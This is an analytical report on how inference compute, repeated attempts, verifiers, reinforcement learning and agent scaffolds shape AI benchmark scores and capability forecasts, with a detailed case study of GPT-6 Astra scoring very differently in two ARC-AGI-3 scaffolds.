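If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 100 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance that at least one is right, and 500 give more than 99 percent.

For a whole test, a forecaster has to calculate this for each problem and then average the results. Putting the average pass rate into the formula overestimates the score, because extra attempts don't help on problems the model has already solved or on those it can't solve at all. In the invented example below, two models have the same score on one attempt.

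| Attempts per problem | Model A: 10% pass rate on every problem | Model B: 20% on half the problems, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

An ordinary score therefore can't show how much a model will gain from repeated attempts. The forecaster also needs to know how pass rates vary from problem to problem.

A right answer among 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it. Picking an answer at random gives a success rate of p, the same as a single attempt. Taking the most common answer works if the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but if it makes one particular mistake more often, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

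A checker solves the problem only if it rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose that it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and that the user submits the first answer it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is right is:

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If p is 1 percent and f is 5 percent, the result is about 17 percent, regardless of the number of attempts. If p stays the same and f is 0.1 percent, the result is 91 percent. A program's test suite or a proof checker can be that strict, but few people have a comparable check for a business plan or a medical opinion.

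The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much models gain from learning whether their answers are right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI large inference budgets and let them submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was right, and in the other they learned only that it had been received. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, resubmitting added 25.2 points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Models could check some of their own work on FrontierMath by running code, but the sample of 12 problems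 was also too small to reveal much.

The scoring was lenient even without a signal, because the researchers counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Search and teams of agents

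Search uses a checker before a solution is complete. The software has the model propose several next steps, scores each partial solution, and continues from the best ones. This saves the computation that independent attempts would use to finish bad solutions. Search depends heavily on the scorer, which is usually a second model trained to estimate whether a step will lead to a right answer.

Such a scorer can fail on solutions from a model whose work it wasn't trained on. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a scorer on a public collection of human judgements of GPT-4's solutions, then used it to choose among solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. It was easy to find wrong PaLM 2 solutions that the scorer rated highly, probably because PaLM 2's mistakes differed from GPT-4's. They had to train a new scorer on PaLM 2's own attempts. DeepSeek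 tried tree search early in the development of R1 but gave it up because it couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search.

With the new scorer, the best way to use a given amount of compute depended on the problem. The model did best on easier problems by revising its answer several times, since its first attempt usually took roughly the right approach. Harder problems required separate attempts or a search over different approaches. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell's team matched the best of many independent attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question and left that compute out of the comparison.

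Several agents can also divide the work. In the simplest arrangement, copies of one model work separately and the software picks a result, so the mathematics of repeated attempts applies. More complex systems split a project into parts or have one agent criticise another. McFadyen and colleagues tested only the simple arrangement, comparing one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Short parallel runs did best on question-and-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. They were least useful on tasks that build up over many steps, such as software engineering, because each new run starts from nothing.

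Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train agents to work together instead. The gain from cooperation would then depend on the model as well as the software around it, and forecasters could not reliably estimate its size from the results of today's prompted teams.

### How much training compute can test-time compute replace?

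In the best-known direct comparison, Snell and colleagues gave a small model extra test-time compute and gave a model with about 14 times as many parameters one attempt at each question. Total compute was the same for both.

The amount of thinking the small model can afford follows from the counting rules. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and answering takes about 2, so a model with 14 times the parameters costs 14 times as much both to train and to run. If the small model spends everything it has saved on answering, it can multiply its compute per answer by:

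M + 3(M − 1)/R

M is the ratio of the two models' sizes, here 14. R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, assuming ordinary answers, divided by the number it was trained on. Snell's team tried three values of R.

| Tokens written in use per training token (R) | Compute per answer for the small model, as a multiple of one ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
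| 22 | 16 |

The small model with extra test-time compute usually did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions from MATH, or when use was light. On the hardest questions, or with heavy use, the larger model was generally the better use of compute. Test-time compute helped very little on the hardest questions, whichever method was used. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and test-time compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'".

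The set-up favours the small model in some respects. The larger model got no extra thinking time. It also had 14 times the parameters but the same amount of training text, which the Chinchilla results show is a poor way to use more compute. Snell's team also fine-tuned the small model to revise its answers or check its steps.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case of test-time compute making up for model size, this time on competition mathematics. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using the best test-time method for each case, beat Llama 3.1 with 405 billion on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The larger model again reasoned through each problem only once. A small model already has most of the knowledge these tests require, so the same result is unlikely on a test of obscure facts.

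Epoch AI's tenfold compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models is a central estimate from a wide range. Epoch calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Estimates for other pairs of models, and for MATH and a mock version of AIME, ranged from 1 to 100 times. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which base models it used, so Epoch had to guess some of the pairs. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

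They also split the gain for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about evenly between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ord objected that the model writes about twice as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off, so part of the apparent training gain came from longer answers. Ord then compared the two models at equal answer lengths, assuming, as Epoch AI had, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

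| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Separating training compute from test-time compute helps in working out costs, because the developer pays for training once and someone pays for longer reasoning at every use. The distinction is less helpful for explaining the gains, because the model learned to reason productively at such length during training.

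The conversion into training compute is also uncertain. Another Epoch AI estimate is that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, the 24 points in the table would correspond to a hundredfold increase, the top of the range that Epoch AI gave for reasoning models.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated the trade-off between training compute and inference tokens from the scores of many public models. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, although the paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The ratio in inference compute is probably lower still, because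 each token usually takes less computation on a smaller model.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the gain from each extra token also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. In all the periods studied, scores eventually stopped rising as models used more tokens.

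### A scaling law with attempts built in

All these comparisons take finished models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they already know how many attempts it will get. Their "Train-to-Test" laws, or T² for short, include both sorts of compute. The simpler version adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

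L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and k is the number of attempts. L is now the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over the problems in a set of tasks. G and γ are fitted constants that describe how fast extra attempts reduce L. The developer has a training budget of 6ND operations and a separate answering budget of 2Nk operations per answer token, so a smaller model gets more attempts. The answering budget that gives a 70-billion-parameter model one attempt gives a 7-billion model 10 and a 1-billion model 70.

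This version assumes that extra attempts lower L by the same amount for every model. That is a strong assumption, since Schaeffer's team found that the exponent on training compute changed with the number of attempts. Roberts and colleagues therefore built a second version that predicts pass@k directly. It models how pass rates vary across problems and lets that variation depend on N and D, which accounts for the difference between models A and B in the example above.

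Under both versions, once repeated attempts count towards the compute budget, developers should train much smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The researchers fitted the laws to 106 small models, then trained new ones in the recommended range. The new models beat the Chinchilla-style models on equal answering budgets, and still did so after fine-tuning.

This is the closest anyone has come to fixing the scaling law itself instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards, but it covers a narrow case. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, such as completing a passage, and the law was extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP without a test at that scale. It applies to repeated sampling, not long chains of reasoning, and pass@k assumes a perfect checker.

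### Reinforcement learning follows its own curves

The pre-training laws don't cover the training that produces a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning adds no parameters and little new text. The result depends on which problems the developer chooses, how reliable the grader is and how well the model does at the start. Including the extra operations in C ≈ 6ND would wrongly treat them as pre-training on more text.

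Khatri and colleagues tried to give reinforcement learning a law of its own. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, they trained models on maths problems and measured pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from training. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent on it. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 40 percent after 10,000 hours and 56 percent after 100,000. Unlimited further training would add only four more points.

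Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extrapolate by factors of two and about three, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. They also use data from the early part of the same run, so the developer has to begin the expensive training before making the forecast.

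The ceiling depended on details of the method. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. Model size mattered even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. An outsider who knows how much compute a company used for this stage, but not its method, can't tell which curve applies.

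In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar curves and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject tested. On most of their maths tests, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) but lowered pass@1,024 (the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) compared with the base model. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1,024 rose from 34 to 51 percent.

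Their explanation is that training makes the model favour strategies that already work. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A model that always uses its best strategy does better on the first attempt but keeps failing on a problem that needs an unusual one. The curves of the base model and the reasoning model can therefore cross, so which model is "more capable" depends on the number of attempts.

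Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning also gives poor returns per unit of compute. In OpenAI's o1 charts, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with a hundredfold increase in test-time compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, was consistent with this estimate. It showed accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. Using older estimates of how training compute trades off against test-time compute, Ord calculated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

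Developers could at first afford large increases in reinforcement learning compute because they began with so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Grok 4 had apparently reached that point by July 2025, according to a chart from xAI. Ord expected the rising cost to slow progress.

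The arithmetic about cost is sound, but the rate of return comes from a few company charts of results on one mathematics competition. Khatri's results show that a better method can raise both the efficiency and the ceiling, so the rate for o1 and o3 may not hold for their successors. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has moved faster since reasoning models arrived. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a gain of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

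### Gains beyond the longest effort in training

Reinforcement learning also affects how far the test-time curve extends. During training, a model reasons up to some maximum length. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates models that stop improving at about that length from models that keep improving beyond it, and calls the continued improvement "compute extrapolation". For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning shows compute extrapolation if it does better with a million.

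A single very long training task could distort this comparison, so Tillman measures from a more robust point. Take the effort per task, T, such that 99 percent of the training compute went to tasks using no more than T. Anything beyond T at test time counts as extrapolation. Two numbers then describe it:

- The ceiling is the multiple of T at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times T, its ceiling is 20.
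- The slope compares the gains beyond T with the earlier trend. Fit a curve f to performance below T and extend it. The slope is the number p for which f(T) + p × [f(x) − f(T)] equals the actual performance at a larger effort x.

For example, suppose a model scores 50 percent at T and the earlier trend predicts 70 percent at ten times T. If the model scores 60 percent instead, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that extra thinking helps as much as it did within the training range, and a slope of 0 would mean that it no longer helps.

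Tillman places o1 and R1 among the models that stopped improving beyond the maximum compute per task used in training. In Tillman's view, developers have begun to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't check this directly because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

Compute extrapolation makes a test with a fixed budget much harder to interpret. If a model's gains stop at T, a test that allows that much reasoning shows roughly the best score the model can reach by reasoning longer. If the gains continue past T, the score is a lower bound, and the tester can't tell how much higher it could go without running a longer test. Two models with the same score at a small budget may also score very differently at a large one.

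AISI's tests show how large the effect can be, whatever its cause. Until recently, extra budget rarely changed the results of its cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with 80 percent reliability, on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. On 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours with the same reliability. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

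Other tests are far less sensitive. McFadyen and colleagues averaged scores over six models and compared those at the upper end of the usual budgets with those at much larger budgets.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
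| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming tests already had large budgets, so their small gains are unsurprising, but HealthBench scores hardly changed even with 600 times as many tokens. Newer models generally benefited more from large budgets than older ones, mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more consistently. These results don't show how much of the gain is compute extrapolation in Tillman's sense, because the researchers didn't know the training budgets and also let models resubmit answers and summarise their earlier work to free up memory.

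### Cost, longer tasks and larger models

A high score matters less if nobody can afford the reasoning needed to reach it. Ord points out that the longest reasoning in the Claude comparison used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers, and that users pay for those tokens on every task. Leading companies already spent more on running their models than on training them. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, judges that on most current tasks agents' scores flatten sooner than people's as spending rises, though this could change. Where that pattern holds, hiring a person is a better use of the money beyond some budget.

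But rising token use doesn't always mean that each gain is getting more expensive. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that bigger tasks take more work for models, as they do for people. Writing ten programs takes about ten times as many tokens as writing one. Redwood therefore suggests measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If models complete longer tasks at the same share, the improvement is sustainable and shouldn't be attributed to extra thinking. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrated the argument with invented data.

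AISI's results give the argument some support. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, the number of tokens agents needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The jump from 2 to 14 hours partly fits this pattern. The budget rose 20-fold and task length rose sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work rose only about threefold. Longer tasks account for most of the increase, and the rest is closer to what Ord described.

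Longer reasoning doesn't remove the need for a capable model either. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. One was adding up a list of n numbers. The models could reason for up to 75,000 tokens, but the probability of a right answer still fell roughly exponentially as n grew:

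p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on the smallest problems, p_∞ is the rate on very large ones, and ν sets how quickly the rate declines between them. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. With p₀ = 1 and p_∞ = 0, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 percent of the time and the largest about 76 percent. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models could handle larger problems, with diminishing returns. The larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens to reach their answers.

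This supports forecasts based on model size, at least within one family whose models have the same freedom to reason. DeepSeek built four of the models on Alibaba's Qwen and the largest on Meta's Llama, so the family is not entirely uniform. The models also had no tools. A short program solves all four puzzles exactly, so a model that could write and run one would avoid most of the decline.

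## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: the same model in two scaffolds

Laber's team compared models of different sizes and gave none of them tools. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general reasoning, tested one model in two scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold and 98.6 percent in the other. The model's training compute was the same in both runs, so no formula that uses training compute alone could have predicted both scores.

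### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, at each turn, presses one of a few keys, undoes a move or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished it.

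The score depends on how few moves a system needs to finish each level:

level score = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of moves the system made, and h is the number made by a fairly good human player, for example the third-best of five who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many moves as this player gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating the human baseline is capped. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as moves, so a system can reason for any length of time before acting.

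Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level with 26 percent more moves than the baseline would score 63 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

The foundation made 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. The public games are easier than the others and qualitatively different from them, so scores on different sets can't be compared directly.

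When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two later models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

### The two settings OpenAI changed in July

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its staff found when they examined the model's attempts.

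The foundation had kept its software simple so that every company's model would face the same conditions. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to interpret the game again at every turn without the plans behind its earlier moves, and eventually without a record of some of those moves.

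OpenAI turned on two settings in its API. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next, and compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting its beginning. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gave no separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which mattered more.

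OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out scaffolds built for it but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

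But that headline's claim doesn't follow from the results, because Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent on the foundation's official test, while Sol's 38.3 percent came from the easier public games.

### Astra at each level of effort

The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on the semi-private games and published the results on 3 September, the day OpenAI announced the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had done with Sol.

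The foundation repeated the test at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
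| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |

In the Standard harness, Astra's scores at medium and maximum reasoning effort differed by 24 points. In the Provider Adapter, scores varied little with effort and in no consistent order, which is common near the top of a scale. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

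A curve of score against test-time compute, like those OpenAI drew for o1, would therefore look very different in the two scaffolds. This is probably because extra reasoning in the Standard harness partly made up for lost memory, giving the model more time to reconstruct its understanding of a game at every turn. A model that still has its earlier work needs less time.

The higher-scoring adapter runs also cost less than the Standard runs, by a third at maximum effort and 60 percent at medium effort. ARC Prize explains that runs generally cost less at higher effort because Astra finished games in fewer moves and so needed fewer model calls. ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds. TNW reports that the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens on these and were about 3.7 times as fast.

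That figure of 167 also helps to explain the low Standard scores. With 55 games and at least five effort levels, there were at least 275 combinations, and Astra solved nearly all of them in the adapter. So in the Standard harness it probably failed to finish many games, rather than finishing them all with a few extra moves.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 percent, which many news reports compared with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the two scores came from different scaffolds. A fair comparison requires testing both models in both scaffolds on the same games.

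| Semi-private games | Standard harness | Reasoning retained and conversations compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No comparable score (38.3% on the public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the left-hand column, the new model, Astra, scored eight times as much as Sol with the same scaffold and games. That 55-point rise is larger than the 36 points Astra gained from the better scaffold.

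Without the missing score, the gain can't be divided exactly between the model and the scaffold. The score rose by 91 points from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra in the Provider Adapter. If the model changes first, it accounts for 55 of those points (60 percent) and the scaffold for 36. If the scaffold changes first, the split depends on what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games with both settings on. One guess is that the settings would have multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, as they did on the public games. Sol would then have scored about 22 percent, so the scaffold would account for 15 points and the model for 76 (84 percent).

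The order matters because the two changes reinforce each other. Keeping a record of past reasoning helps more when the reasoning is good. The benefit of a scaffold therefore depends on the model, as it does with chain of thought.

Even the 55-point rise does not isolate the effect of training compute. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so its methods changed as well. The improvement was also uneven. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra gave far fewer made-up answers on the firm's knowledge test but did worse on several other tests, including scientific programming and long-context reasoning. An accurate forecast of the index would therefore not have predicted the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

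Later models show similar gaps. In the foundation's December results, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3 percent in the Standard harness and 100 percent with a provider adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Astra led Argon by 20.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with adapters, where both were at or near the maximum score. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2 percent.

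A perfect score on these games is also weak evidence about everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wanted, and found that feedback on it was mostly negative. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 must also work out an unstated goal, but each game has a definite winning state, which an office task may not have.

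### Did the scaffold add an ability or remove a handicap?

One explanation for Astra's two scores is that the adapter gave the model something it lacked, a working memory that lasts through a long game. On this explanation, the model and memory together can do things that the model can't do alone.

The other explanation is that training had already produced the ability and the Standard harness prevented the model from using it. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation. A scaffold that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions unlike its training, so the score is a poor measure of what the model learned.

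The handicap explanation fits the evidence from the two settings better. The adapter has no knowledge of the games and makes no decisions for the model. Astra scored higher in the adapter with about half as many tokens, whereas scaffolds such as LATS raised scores by using far more computation on each answer. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next.

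The Standard harness still tests a useful skill, because it lets a model write notes for itself and the model has to decide what to write down. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 percent shows that a model can do well under those conditions. The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. The Standard score is a reasonable measure of how well a model copes with an unfamiliar and limited interface, but it is misleading when treated as the most the model can do.

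Some scaffolds built for the benchmark, however, clearly supply the ability themselves. The foundation published one that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, so it would get the same score without a model.

The two explanations have different consequences for a forecast. If the scaffold removed a handicap, training compute might still predict what a model can do, as long as the forecaster fits the curve to scores from well-chosen scaffolds. The scores of under 1 percent in spring 2026 would then be partly a result of deleted reasoning, and anyone who had extrapolated from them would need to retest the earlier models with better elicitation and refit the curve.

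If the scaffold added an ability, the forecaster would have to do more than test old models better. They would also have to predict which scaffolds people will build, when, and which models those scaffolds will suit, none of which follows from training compute. A model could also become more capable months after its release, with no further training, because somebody wrote better software for it.

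Developers eventually build some of these additions into the models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of how OpenAI trained o1. The foundation expects the same to happen with the best general ideas from today's scaffolds. Scores in a plain scaffold would then rise for reasons that have little to do with the amount of training compute.

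### Large and small effects elsewhere

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually favourable test for a scaffold that improves memory, because a game can take hundreds of moves and the model learns the rules only from what happened earlier. Even here, the benefit varies widely between games. A team at Duke University built a scaffold that let a model search its record of the game by writing Python code. On a variant of one game, the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored zero with or without it. The team had designed the scaffold around three of the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* cites the contrast as evidence that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

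Later scaffolds have done better across many games. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent in its scaffold, compared with 30.2 percent in the official test. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a scaffold in which Opus 5 cleared every level. These results may not be directly comparable with the official score, because the foundation reserves the semi-private games for its own testing and outside developers normally work with the public ones. Some of the difference may come from the public games being easier and from developers having studied them.

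The foundation's annual competition gives stronger evidence, because it scores entries on games the entrants haven't seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card. The model ran inside OpenAI's Codex software, tested its guesses about each game with short sequences of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The best version scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, and a rival entry from Tufa Labs won the final round with 72.56 percent.

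Both scores are slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent in the Standard harness, although the games were different. A forecaster who ranked these systems by model size or cost would not have expected such similar scores. But the scaffold doesn't explain the whole result, because Frieder also used reinforcement learning to improve the model for one of the selected entries. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

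SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, provides another comparison. In 2024 the Princeton researchers who built the SWE-agent scaffold tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of its tasks. The model fixed 18 percent of the bugs with their interface, which has commands for viewing and editing files designed for a language model. It fixed 11 percent with an ordinary command line, and less than 3 percent with no agent loop, when it was given only a selection of relevant files and one chance to write the fix. Most of the gain came from letting the model act and see the results, and the better interface added a smaller but substantial amount.

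Once a scaffold provides these basics, further changes can make little difference. In early 2026 METR compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with two commercial coding products, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5). Neither product gave a statistically significant improvement in the length of task the model could complete. This fits the finding, described earlier, that elaborate scaffolds add little for strong models doing machine-learning engineering. METR's result is also a useful check on the ARC-AGI-3 case. Companies have worked hard to improve Claude Code and Codex, so if a better scaffold always produced a large gain, METR should have found one.

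In these results, a scaffold matters most when it supplies something essential that was missing, such as memory in a long game or the ability to run code. Replacing one adequate scaffold with another usually changes the score much less. This helps forecasters somewhat, because scores from adequate scaffolds may be comparable with one another. It doesn't help with a new kind of task, where nobody yet knows what an adequate scaffold has to include.

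Researchers have also tried to find scaling laws for agent systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first published in December 2025 by Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with four ways of organising a team, using models from three companies in 180 combinations of model, team and task. On a financial analysis task that agents could divide into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams tended to help less when a single agent was already doing well.

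Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to these results. It explained roughly half of the variation in performance on data left out of the fit, and it correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents in 87 percent of held-out cases. It is useful for choosing a scaffold, but it predicts performance much less precisely than scaling laws predict loss. Like the method of Ruan and colleagues, it needs test results from finished models, because its inputs include how capable the model is and how well a single agent performs.

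## Forecasts by date, and the faster trend after 2024

Anyone forecasting a year ahead has no test results for the models they are predicting, and usually doesn't know how much compute those models will be trained with. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute in 2023, and most leading developers now keep theirs secret. Release dates are public, so many forecasters have switched to using them instead of compute.

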